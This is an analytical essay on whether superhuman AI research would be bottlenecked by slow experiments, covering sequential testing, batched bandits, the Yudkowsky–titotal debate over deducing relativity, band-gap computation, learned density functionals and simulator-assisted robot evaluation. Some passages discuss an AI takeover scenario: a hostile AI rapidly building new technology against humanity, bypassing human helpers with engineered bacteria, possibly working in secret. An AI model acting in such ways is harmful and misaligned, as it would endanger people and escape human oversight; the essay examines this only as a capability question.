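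An agent that halved the remaining items after each result would also need ten tests, but it would have to run them one after another. If each test takes 5 days, that would take 50 days instead of 5. Pooling also changes which questions the agent can ask. In the submarine game, a player who could test half the grid at once would need six questions instead of about 32.

The binary plan fails if there are two faults. If items 1 and 2 are both faulty, the results wrongly identify item 3. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 items, so any plan that always finds the right pair needs at least 19 tests. The agent can still choose all the pools in advance. If it accepts a small chance of error, this takes at most a constant multiple of the tests needed when choosing the pools one after another. Above a fault rate of about 38%, it is best to test each item separately.

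### When to wait for a result

An agent can make some savings only if it looks at results as they come in. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, presented a method he had developed for wartime quality control. After each observation, the agent calculates how many times more probable the data so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. It stops as soon as this ratio passes an upper or a lower limit.

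Suppose the agent applies the method to the bench test, which is right 90% of the time, and sets the limits at 19 to 1 in either direction, the usual choice for error risks of about 5%. Each favourable verdict multiplies the ratio by 9 and each unfavourable one divides it by 9, so the agent stops once it has two more verdicts of one kind than of the other. If the errors are independent, it needs 2.4 tests on average and is right 98.8% of the time. Taking the majority verdict from a fixed number of tests would require five tests to be at least as accurate.

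| How the agent runs the week-long bench test | Average tests | Average weeks | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at once, majority verdict | 5 | 1 | 99.1% |
| One at a time, until one verdict leads by two | 2.4 | 2.4 | 98.8% |
| Two at a time, until both give the same verdict | 2.4 | 1.2 | 98.8% |

Running the tests one at a time halves their number but more than doubles the time. Running them in pairs saves as many tests and takes 1.2 weeks on average. A lead of two can appear only after an even number of tests, so checking the results after every test saves no more tests than checking after every pair.

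In the standard bell-curve case, with equal limits on both kinds of error, Wald's method reduces the average number of observations by 36% to 75%, with larger reductions when the agent demands more certainty. But the agent must allow for repeated looks at the data when it sets its limits. If it applies the ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, then when there is no real difference it will still report one about 14% of the time. Trials that stop early because of a positive result also tend to overestimate the effect.

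### How few rounds can be enough

An agent that acts while it learns faces a harder version of the problem, because each test of a bad option does harm. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies how often such an agent has to look at its results. In the paper's model, each of T patients receives one of two treatments, and the agent sees the outcomes only at the end of each batch of patients. The agent's regret is the total benefit that patients lose because it did not give everyone the better treatment.

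An agent that checks the results after every patient can keep its worst-case regret over T patients to about √T. If it checks only after each of M batches, its lowest possible worst-case regret is about T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2/3 for two batches, 4/7 for three, 8/15 for four and 16/31 for five, which is already close to 1/2. For a million patients, the regrets are about 10,000, 2,700, 1,600 and 1,250, compared with 1,000 for an agent that checks after every patient.

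The number of batches an agent needs to match √T regret grows like log log T, where T is the number of patients. It is about four for a million patients and about five for a trillion.

In the method of Perchet and colleagues, the agent splits each batch evenly between the treatments and then checks whether one is clearly better. If so, all the remaining patients receive it. If neither is clearly better before the last batch, the agent gives that batch the treatment with the better average so far. Batch sizes matter a great deal. With a million patients in five equal batches, 100,000 people would receive the worse treatment before the agent saw any results. The method for minimising worst-case regret instead starts with a batch of only a few thousand and makes later ones much larger.

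Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that measures outcomes six months after treatment. It would take a year and a half with their batch sizes, but up to 28 years with UCB2, an established algorithm that may need 56 batches. UCB2 usually had lower regret in their simulations. But when outcomes followed a bell curve and there were 10,000 to 40,000 patients, their method did better with 5 batches than UCB2 did with about 50.

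The result assumes that outcomes are independent, their probabilities don't change over time, extreme outcomes are rare and the agent knows the number of patients in advance. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) shows that a number of batches of the order of log log T is also enough for any fixed number of treatments, up to logarithmic factors. But the guarantee covers only the worst case. If one treatment is much better than the other, a fully adaptive agent discovers this early and does far better than √T. To match that agent for every size of difference, a batched agent needs a number of batches that grows like log T, which is about 14 for a million patients.

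These results make it plausible that a careful agent could cut 20 rounds to 5 when choosing among options it can list at the start. In much of research, the options can't all be listed at the start, because the result of one experiment often suggests a new one.

### What parallel experiments cannot do

An agent can sometimes avoid waiting for an experiment's result by running the follow-ups to every possible result at the same time. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, each calling for a different follow-up. Running all ten follow-ups alongside the original experiment takes 11 experiments in one round, instead of 2 experiments in two rounds. A chain of three such steps would need 111 experiments, and a chain of ten would need more than a billion.

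A better reasoner could rule out most outcomes beforehand. If only two remained plausible at each step, the ten-step chain would take 1,023 experiments, which a large automated facility might manage. Prediction and parallel equipment are therefore more useful together. But even an agent that predicted perfectly would have to wait if the next step used something that the last one produced, such as a purified protein or an animal that has recovered from an infection.

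Alternatively, the agent may be able to act without knowing which explanation is true. It could fit the vibrating devices with both a cooler and tighter bearings, which would work whether heat was the cause or the effect. If this costs less than finding out, the agent has no reason to run the experiment.

Parallel runs can't shorten a single long process. If 1,825 devices run for one day, they accumulate a total of five years of operation. When devices fail at a constant rate whatever their age, this is about as informative as running one device for five years and replacing it whenever it fails. When devices fail because their parts wear out, the agent learns almost nothing about the fifth year, because none of the devices is more than a day old. The agent could wear the parts out faster with heat or heavy loads, but it would then be measuring a proxy for wear in normal use.

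An agent can't repeat an event that happens only once, such as a particular volcanic eruption or the public's first reaction to a new technology, so it can only prepare to measure more of it. Engineers have a similar problem with space probes, which are too expensive to launch often. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* points out that they pack as many experiments as they can into each probe and add general-purpose equipment controlled from Earth, so they can try new ideas without another launch. Instruments for measuring an eruption have to be in place before it starts, so the agent has to choose them without knowing which measurements will matter.

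## Thought experiments and episodes from the history of science

We can't tell from mathematical limits how close a real reasoner could come to them. People who disagree about this often argue from imagined cases and the history of physics, and both sides use Einstein's theory of gravity as an example.

### Yudkowsky's story

*That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes arrive at regular intervals only when viewed through telescopes on Earth, where they form a sequence of bits.

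The scientists find structure in the sequence long before they understand it. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits resemble each other, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a picture with rows of 512 points. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when the grid has 256 rows and 4,194,304 bits. After years of study, two theories survive. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to a simple rule. To avoid theories that merely fit the data, the scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well their models predict the other 224.

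Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automata. The physicists start working out how the objects move. After another ten years, they have to make major revisions to their equations because of the third grid. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame if it showed a bent blade of grass.

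The aliens are slower and less intelligent than the humans, who eventually outwit them. But by then, besides studying pictures, the humans have read the aliens' physics papers, learned more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, and sent instructions to the aliens' laboratories.

### What a webcam can't see

titotal (2023), a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied to the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply concedes that the first few frames would teach the machine a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move farther across the picture than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can reveal acceleration. After that the gains shrink quickly, because once the machine knows that the apple accelerates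 at a constant rate, frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20.

According to Newton, every mass attracts every other. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples. At 30 frames a second, a fifteenth of a second passes between the first frame and the third. In that time the attraction would move each apple by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

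Averaging over a vast number of videos wouldn't solve the problem. Two apples side by side change the flow of air around each other, and this may pull them together slightly every time. An agent that doesn't know about wind couldn't separate this pull from gravity.

To an observer who has never heard of the Earth, two apples that fall side by side without approaching each other look like evidence against universal attraction. titotal lists several other explanations that fit the frames. The camera may be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground may exert a constant force on everything, falling may depend on an unseen property like electric charge, or objects may speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away.

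Even an agent that assumed attraction couldn't tell how the force weakens with distance. Under an inverse-square law, the apple's acceleration changes by about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall, and under an inverse-cube law by about five. No webcam could measure the difference.

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects in 1798, but he needed apparatus that isolated it from other influences. titotal mentions a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance (a rod on a thin wire that twists under tiny forces) and an enclosure to keep out wind and vibration. A camera filming an orchard without such apparatus won't record equivalent data.

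The reply opens with a trick question about how a machine could work out relativity from a picture of an apple and one of some grass. Both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

### Having a hypothesis and confirming it

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames of the apple, and relativity a fairly high one after the two still pictures. On a weaker reading, the machine would only write down the equations, as mathematicians invent geometries that nobody has a use for. titotal objects that a monkey at a typewriter could do as much.

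Yudkowsky's own wording falls somewhere between these readings. Solomonoff's ideal learner would have every computable law, including relativity, on its list before it saw anything. Relativity's presence on the list after three frames therefore doesn't show what the learner gained from the apple, because the frames can only change the probability it assigns to each law.

Watching an apple fall near the ground would hardly change an agent's odds between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, because their predictions for the fall differ by roughly one part in a billion.

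The agent's opinion of relativity would then depend almost entirely on its prior. "Everything accelerates downwards" fits the three frames as well as Newton's or Einstein's equation and is simpler than either, so the agent would have no good reason to bet on relativity. This would hold even if Einstein's equation is about as simple as Newton's to a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as people find flat geometry, as a defender of Yudkowsky could plausibly argue.

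titotal is right about the apple claim, unless it means only that the machine would think of the theory. But thinking of a theory early is very useful, because the agent then knows what to measure. Nobody without some theory about gravity and light would photograph the stars next to an eclipsed sun to see whether they had shifted. A much better reasoner could plausibly reach the right hypothesis from far fewer observations than people needed, and waste less time on uninformative experiments. titotal accepts that an AI with the same information as human physicists could work out the laws far faster than they did, but thinks it would still need the experiments.

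### Two attempts to decode a message

In June 2022, a LessWrong contributor set up a small test of whether reasoners with limited computing power can do anything like what Yudkowsky's scientists do. *Contest: An Alien Message* gave readers a binary file and about two weeks to describe the process that had generated it, preferably as a short program. The participants worked together and solved it in two days.

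They first noticed that each block of 64 bits made sense as a number in the standard format computers use for decimals. This turned the file into 2,095 numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. The eventual solver saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one, and found the rest of the rule by experimenting with the numbers. The generating program reads through its own output as it runs. If either of the next two numbers has an absolute value above 2, it appends half of the first. Otherwise it appends their product plus one, their difference, and the negative of that difference. A few lines of code reproduced all 134,080 bits.

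One participant, who had argued earlier that people couldn't decode arbitrary files, was disappointed that the contest used such a common number format. An unknown file is hard to decode largely because there are so many ways to read it. *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, a harder follow-up, agrees that the first puzzle was too easy and adds that each number depended in a simple way on just two earlier ones. The new file came from a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run, and the person who set the puzzle didn't expect anyone to solve it.

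A short program can therefore produce output that is extremely hard to trace back to it, and finding the program may take more computation than a real agent will ever have.

In May 2023, a European Space Agency spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message for an art project called A Sign in Space. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* describes the project as a test of people's ability to understand such a signal. An agency report quoted on Slashdot says that about 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. A father and daughter took a year to work out that its five clusters of dots represented five amino acids.

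Both puzzles were easier than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because their human designers used number formats and chemistry that the solvers already knew. Neither required solvers to infer a law of nature from a recording made for another purpose. The results show that groups of people can find hidden structure surprisingly quickly, and that the time they need varies greatly with the code used.

### Six substitutes for a slow test

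*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues from scientific practice rather than from the apple example. It lists six ways an agent can use extra thought to avoid a slow test.

| Substitute | Example | What the agent still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in earlier observations | Robot control learned entirely in simulation | Records that contain the answer |
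| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Clocks on satellites instead of an eclipse | The equipment for the faster test |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel | Nine one-day tests instead of one five-day test | Errors that the tests don't share |
| Test many things at once and untangle the results | Eight objects weighed together | A correct model of how the causes combine |
| Build something that runs the experiments faster | One bacterium that makes every drug the agent wants to try | Time to build it and check that it works |
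| Build a device that works under all of the ten best guesses | Satellites prepared for both theories of gravity | A design that suits every guess, with the truth among them |

Some of the six only move the delay to an earlier stage. For example, the supplement suggests that an AI might create a bacterium that responds to radio signals, to avoid waiting for slow humans to carry out its instructions. The AI would first have to develop the bacterium using the slow methods it is meant to replace. This would save time only in a long programme of experiments.

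According to the supplement, the first substitute is often available and the others sometimes are. The argument depends on how often the others are available, and the supplement's evidence on this consists mainly of historical cases.

### How physicists tested relativity

General relativity predicts that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to check this during a solar eclipse. According to the supplement, this test on new data came after an eight-year wait that didn't hold up any real scientific progress.

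Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915 and the eclipse that tested it was on 29 May 1919, so the wait was about three and a half years, not eight. Eight years would be right counting from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction that the sun would bend starlight by half as much. An eclipse test in 1912 would have contradicted that prediction. He had corrected it by 1915 without eclipse photographs, so the actual history supports the supplement's argument better than the eight-year figure does.

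The supplement mainly argues that careful thinkers didn't need the eclipse, because relativity already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun drifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, a physicist's 2026 article in Science 2.0, calls Einstein's explanation a very good "postdiction" because the theory gave the number without any adjustment, but holds that predicting a new result carries a different weight from explaining a known one.

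Suppose that a wrong theory with no adjustable parameters was equally likely to predict any figure from 0 to 100 arcseconds. It would have a 2% chance of coming within one arcsecond of the right answer, so if the true theory was certain to match, the match multiplies the odds of relativity over such a theory by about 50. This holds whether astronomers made the measurement before or after Einstein's calculation. But if a physicist had tried 50 wrong theories without telling anyone, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them matched. Scientists insist on new predictions partly because they can't see how many failed attempts their colleagues have discarded. An agent that kept a complete record of its own attempts could give old data their full weight, as the supplement says it should.

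Mercury also shows that people can have the decisive observation for decades without understanding it. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes a position paper in which Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind points out that astronomers blamed the anomaly on a hidden planet, which they called Vulcan. The guess was reasonable because they had discovered Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Zahavy argues that a machine that learns only by correcting its errors would also have added a planet, whereas Einstein started by imagining how gravity would feel to someone in free fall. If he is right, explaining the anomaly required a new idea, and a better reasoner might have found it years before 1915.

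At least one project has tried to have a machine repeat the discovery. Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* that the project, Machina Mirabilis, restricted an AI system to early twentieth-century knowledge and that the system failed to discover relativity or quantum physics by itself. One failure by a present-day system is weak evidence about what a reasoner far better than Einstein could discover.

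### The measurements Einstein inherited

The supplement calls Einstein impressive for deducing so much from so little data. He used few facts, but other people had spent decades obtaining them with instruments built for the purpose. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times in a century, so the unexplained drift in its orbit is only about a tenth of an arcsecond each time. Astronomers could detect it only because they had long, precise telescopic records.

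Einstein's idea about free fall also depended on all materials falling at the same rate. A webcam might confirm this to within about one percent. By 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to about one part in twenty million with a torsion balance. The theory's treatment of space and time drew on a century of experiments on electricity, magnetism and the speed of light.

titotal says no amount of intelligence can replace experiments like these, but Einstein didn't have to repeat them. A superhuman agent today would inherit far more measurements than he did, and could also rely on existing results wherever earlier scientists had happened to measure the right things. In a field where nobody has yet built the necessary instrument, as Eötvös did with his balance, the agent would have to build it first.

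The supplement's suggestions for testing relativity faster run into the same difficulty. The supplement proposes looking for the effects of black holes or, for a civilisation with spacecraft, comparing clocks on satellites, which would take less than a day. Relativity predicts that a clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on one on the ground, a difference atomic clocks can easily measure. But the first accurate atomic clock dates from 1955 and the first satellite from 1957, so in 1915 people were some forty years away from being able to run the test. Faster thinkers would have shortened those forty years, but they would still have had to build the rockets.

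The supplement also says that engineers who were unsure about Einstein's theory prepared for both possibilities by giving the first GPS satellites two clocks, one that used the theory and one that didn't. If this is accurate, it was a sensible precaution, but the engineers had only two theories to provide for and a second clock was cheap. They also still needed an experiment, the satellite launch, to find out which clock was right.

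The supplement's remaining case is the Human Genome Project, which did most of its mapping in the last two of its thirteen years. A team that had the final methods from the start could presumably have finished several times faster. Better methods speed up sequencing unusually well because it repeats the same operation an enormous number of times, and sequencing one piece of DNA doesn't depend on the result from another. The case is therefore weak evidence about experiments in which each step depends on the one before.

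### New technology without trial and error

In the same year as Yudkowsky's story, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published a sceptical essay called *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. The title is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take "calendar time", and cells don't metabolise faster because a scientist thinks faster. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers still have to check them against the slow processes they represent.

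Kelly goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider, since Einstein learned something new about Mercury from old observations. The argument about cells is stronger, because it concerns how long the process itself takes. Kelly also expects a superhuman AI to speed up discovery significantly and to ask questions that no human would, but he disputes that the results would come within days.

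The argument resumed in 2022, after Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a hostile AI quickly develops an entirely new technology and uses it against humanity. Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, replied that the scenario assumes the technology works without the long trial and error that human inventors need. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both projects drew on decades of earlier work. For technologies with little earlier work to draw on, Sokolsky counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-produced aeroplane, 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA vaccines to a mass-produced one, and 63 years from an early submarine to one that sank a warship. He concludes that an AI that depended on human hands would also need about 30 years.

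The replies seriously weakened the case for that number. The intervals include long periods when hardly anyone was working on the problem, or when inventors were waiting for better materials. One commenter noted that about 200,000 aeroplanes served in the First World War, so 15 years would be a fairer figure for aviation than 27. Another agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but doubted that it would be as slow as people. Its speed might depend on whether it had to work in secret or had human help.

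Sokolsky's more general point holds up better. If a plan has ten untried steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working the first time, the whole plan has only a 35% chance of working at the first attempt. An agent that can see which step failed and repeat it needs only about 11 single-step attempts on average to finish the plan. Trial and error is therefore a small burden when failures are visible, quick and use few resources, but a much larger one when each attempt takes a year or one failure ends the project.

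Several commenters answered that an agent doesn't need to calculate how every possible material or mechanism behaves, because it can choose steps that use only the ones it understands. If the energy a step requires varies by 5% in ways the agent can't calculate, the agent can supply 10% more than the average. It can also include backups and look for relevant measurements in the huge number of published experiments. If these measures raised the reliability of each step from 90% to 99.5%, the ten-step plan would work the first time about 95% of the time.

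Engineers use margins and backups for the same reason, and this is probably the best argument on Yudkowsky's side. The argument works if the agent knows how large the unpredictable variation is. A 10% margin is enough for 5% variation but not for 50%, and the agent may have no measurements of the variation in a new kind of machine. It could run small, quick experiments to measure this, as other commenters suggested, but that would be trial and error.

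One commenter observed that people who discover something by trial and error often see afterwards how they could have worked it out without experiments. In software, almost every failure looks avoidable in retrospect, yet nobody can develop a large program without repeated testing. Engineers rarely have time to examine a thousand assumptions in advance, but after a failure they know which ones to examine. A much faster reasoner would have the time, but it could check only the assumptions on which somebody had already collected data.

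## Simulations and proxies in place of real trials

An agent that lacks a measurement can sometimes calculate its result. A simulation can replace a real trial only if the agent knows the rules the system follows and the state it starts in, and has enough computing power to run the simulation.

The device from the earlier example fails the second condition unless somebody has measured its cracks. titotal, the computational physicist who replied to Yudkowsky's claim about the apple, makes a similar point about a block of silicon, whose electrical properties depend on its impurities, temperature and pressure, so the laws of physics alone don't determine them. In much of biology the first condition fails as well, because nobody knows all the rules.

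### Known equations that nobody can solve

The third condition is easy to overlook. In 2023 titotal argued that an agent with the right equations and the right starting state may still be unable to calculate the answer, using the example of band gaps. The band gap of a crystal is a range of energies that its electrons can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, an agent can calculate the gap of any perfect crystal from the Schrödinger equation, known since 1926. But titotal concluded that no current method can guarantee a result within 1% of the right answer for an arbitrary new material.

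Every electron repels every other one, so the agent can't treat them separately. It has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If it divides space into 10 points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible places, and N electrons have 1,000^N arrangements. Each additional electron therefore multiplies the memory needed by 1,000. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons, so the agent would have to store 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

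Physicists therefore use approximations. A simple one, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. The computing time of a more accurate method, GW, grows with the fourth power. titotal assumes that an LDA calculation with 100 electrons takes a minute on a 128-core supercomputer, and that the two methods differ only in how their computing time grows.

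| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

LDA often gives half the true band gap or less. In a 2006 comparison, the best version of GW did much better but was still wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. A computer a thousand times faster could treat only ten times as many electrons with LDA in the same time, and only 5.6 times as many with GW.

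A superhuman agent might find a better approximation. titotal replies that there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, and that nobody knows where it lies. This is fair, but the limit could also be far above what physicists have achieved. Some of titotal's readers added that a problem can be intractable in general and still have many easy cases. An agent that needs one good material can look for it among those whose band gaps it can calculate.

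The agent may not need 1% accuracy either, because an error matters only if it changes which material the agent chooses. titotal describes how researchers already take advantage of this. They run a rough simulation on thousands of candidates and discard perhaps 90%, run a more compute-intensive simulation on the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory.

### A learned approximation

LDA is one of hundreds of versions of density functional theory, a method that replaces the arrangements of all the electrons with their density at each point. The method is exact in principle, but nobody has a usable formula for one of its terms, the exchange-correlation functional. Physicists have spent about sixty years designing approximations to it by hand, and the more accurate ones have generally required more computation.

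Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, instead trained a neural network to supply the missing term. The network, Microsoft's Skala, is tiny by current standards, with about 385,000 parameters. Its current version was trained on about 400,000 energy differences between molecules, atoms and their fragments. Most of these came from much slower calculations that agree with experiment to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), the accuracy chemists usually want.

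On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol. The best "hybrid" functional in the comparison has an error of 3.2, but hybrids take about three to six times as long as Skala to evaluate. The best other functional that runs about as fast as Skala has an error of 5.6. To keep the test fair, Luise and colleagues removed from the training data every molecule of more than two atoms that also appears in GMTKN55.

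Skala's accuracy depends closely on its training data. When that data covered only molecules at rest and reacting molecules, Skala predicted molecular shapes no better than an older class of functionals that takes little computation. After the team added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, it matched or beat the best hybrids. It still relies on a separate fixed formula for dispersion, the weak attraction between molecules that haven't bonded, and its training data included very little on transition metals. For strongly correlated systems, whose electrons influence one another too much for the usual reference methods, producing accurate training data at scale is still an unsolved problem.

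In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) later tested Skala on the band gaps of crystals, although it had been trained only on molecules and atoms. Across 15 materials, its average error was 0.43 electronvolts, compared with 1.41 for LDA and 0.435 for HSE, a widely used hybrid. The difference between Skala and HSE is too small to rank them, because using another published measurement of the gap for just one material, boron arsenide, reverses their order.

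This is a large improvement on LDA but still far from titotal's target. An error of 0.43 electronvolts would be more than a third of silicon's band gap, which is about 1.1 electronvolts. Pototschnig and colleagues also took the atoms' positions from experiments. When they had Skala predict the spacing of the atoms in ten other solids, its predictions were too small for all ten, by about 1.6% on average. They suggest this may be partly because the training data lacked crystals.

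In 2023 titotal was unsure whether machine learning would make such calculations more accurate, but mentioned the exchange-correlation term as a place where it might. Machine learning has since improved their accuracy for many molecules, though the agent still has to supply accurate examples of the kind of system it cares about.

### How a flawed simulator saves real trials

An agent can also run a simulator alongside real trials. Suppose it wants to know how well a robot picks up household objects, scored from 0 to 100. It tests the robot on 20 objects chosen at random, and the average score is 75. In simulation, the same 20 objects average 80, but many thousands of objects average 70. The 20 objects were evidently easier than most, so the agent should lower its estimate. If real and simulated scores vary equally widely and have a correlation of 0.9, the best correction is to subtract 0.9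 times the 10-point difference, which gives an estimate of 66. If the correlation is 0.5, the best estimate is 70.

The correction uses only the difference between two simulated averages, so a simulator that is too optimistic by the same amount for every object works as well as an accurate one. The savings depend on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. If the agent knows the simulated average exactly, then

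real trials needed = (1 − ρ²) × trials needed without the simulator

If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, the agent needs only 19% as many real trials for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5 it needs 75%, and with 0.3 it needs 91%. Cutting the number of real trials by 98% would require a correlation of 0.99. The same arithmetic applies to the clinical trial in which an earlier measurement of each patient roughly halved the number of subjects, except that the agent can compute the simulated result rather than measure it.

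Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method of this kind for predictions from any machine-learning model, including one whose errors nobody understands. To estimate an average, the agent first takes the model's average prediction over a large number N of cases that nobody has measured. It then uses n cases that somebody has measured to find the model's average error, and subtracts that error. The 95% confidence interval around the result is

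± 1.96 × √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N)

where σ²₁ is the variance of the model's errors and σ²₂ is the variance of its predictions. Running the model on more cases shrinks the second term towards zero. It does nothing to the first, which only real measurements can reduce.

In one application, researchers tested whether certain chemical modifications of proteins occur more often in regions without a fixed structure. Identifying these regions by measurement is slow, but DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict them. With the predictions, the team needed 316 measured cases to establish the link, compared with 799 without them. Savings in other applications varied widely.

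| What the researchers wanted to establish | Measured cases needed with predictions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Protein modifications are commoner in unstructured regions | 316 | 799 |
| More than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| The median activity of a yeast gene exceeds a set level | 764 | 900 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues also treated the predictions as measurements. In every application, the confidence interval missed the true value. For the proteins, the interval was very narrow and greatly overstated the strength of the link. A large number of biased predictions makes an agent more confident without making it more accurate.

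The basic method subtracts the model's error at full weight, which can make estimates less precise. If predictions and outcomes vary equally widely, the variance of the errors is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the outcomes. With a correlation of 0.9, the agent needs 20% as many measurements as it would without the model, almost the same as with the best correction. With a correlation of 0.5 it needs just as many, and with a correlation of zero it needs twice as many. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a version that gives less weight to poor predictions.

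### What happened with a real robot

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They copied the arm, cameras and table into a simulator and adjusted the lighting until the simulated robot performed as well as possible. Each analysis combined 60 real results with simulations of the same cases and of hundreds of other objects.

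The first policy (the program that controls the robot) had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%.

Under the formula for the best correction, an agent would need about 48 real trials instead of 100, since 1 − 0.72² is about 0.48. The team saved fewer trials, probably in part because their method subtracts the simulator's errors at full weight and guarantees valid confidence intervals even for small samples. Control variates, a method closer to the formula, lack that guarantee. When the team tested control variates with a second simulator standing in for the real world, the intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulations rose.

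The second policy was a fine-tuned version of π0, a general-purpose robot model. With objects in any of four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the team left out the fourth position, which was harder than the others, the correlation fell to about zero and the saving disappeared. The simulator had reproduced the difference between hard and easy positions, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. Running more simulations couldn't make up for this. Even with all four positions, increasing the number of simulations from about 5,000 to 50,000 brought no further gain.

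Badithela and colleagues attribute the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in the world, to mismatches in lighting and texture and to errors in friction and contact forces. A better reasoner could presumably model these more accurately, but it would have to measure the friction of each surface or infer it from real trials. It may also be unable to model some of the variation, because the real robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same starting position.

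### Better proxies or more candidates

Agents also use simulations and other proxies to choose which candidates deserve a real trial. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, test compounds on cells or animals before giving them to patients. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) note that drug discovery technology improved enormously between 1950 and 2010, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold. They argue that either powerful opposing forces cancelled the gains or many of the gains were illusory.

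A simple calculation shows how a huge gain in throughput could achieve so little. Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve, and the agent picks the one with the highest score on a proxy. The expected quality of its choice is the correlation between proxy and quality multiplied by the expected top score, with quality and score both measured in standard deviations above average.

| Correlation of proxy with true quality | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
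|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.92 |

With 1,000 candidates, raising the proxy's correlation with the real outcome from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as testing ten times as many candidates. An agent using a proxy with a correlation of 0.6 does slightly better with a hundred candidates than it would with a million candidates and a correlation of 0.3.

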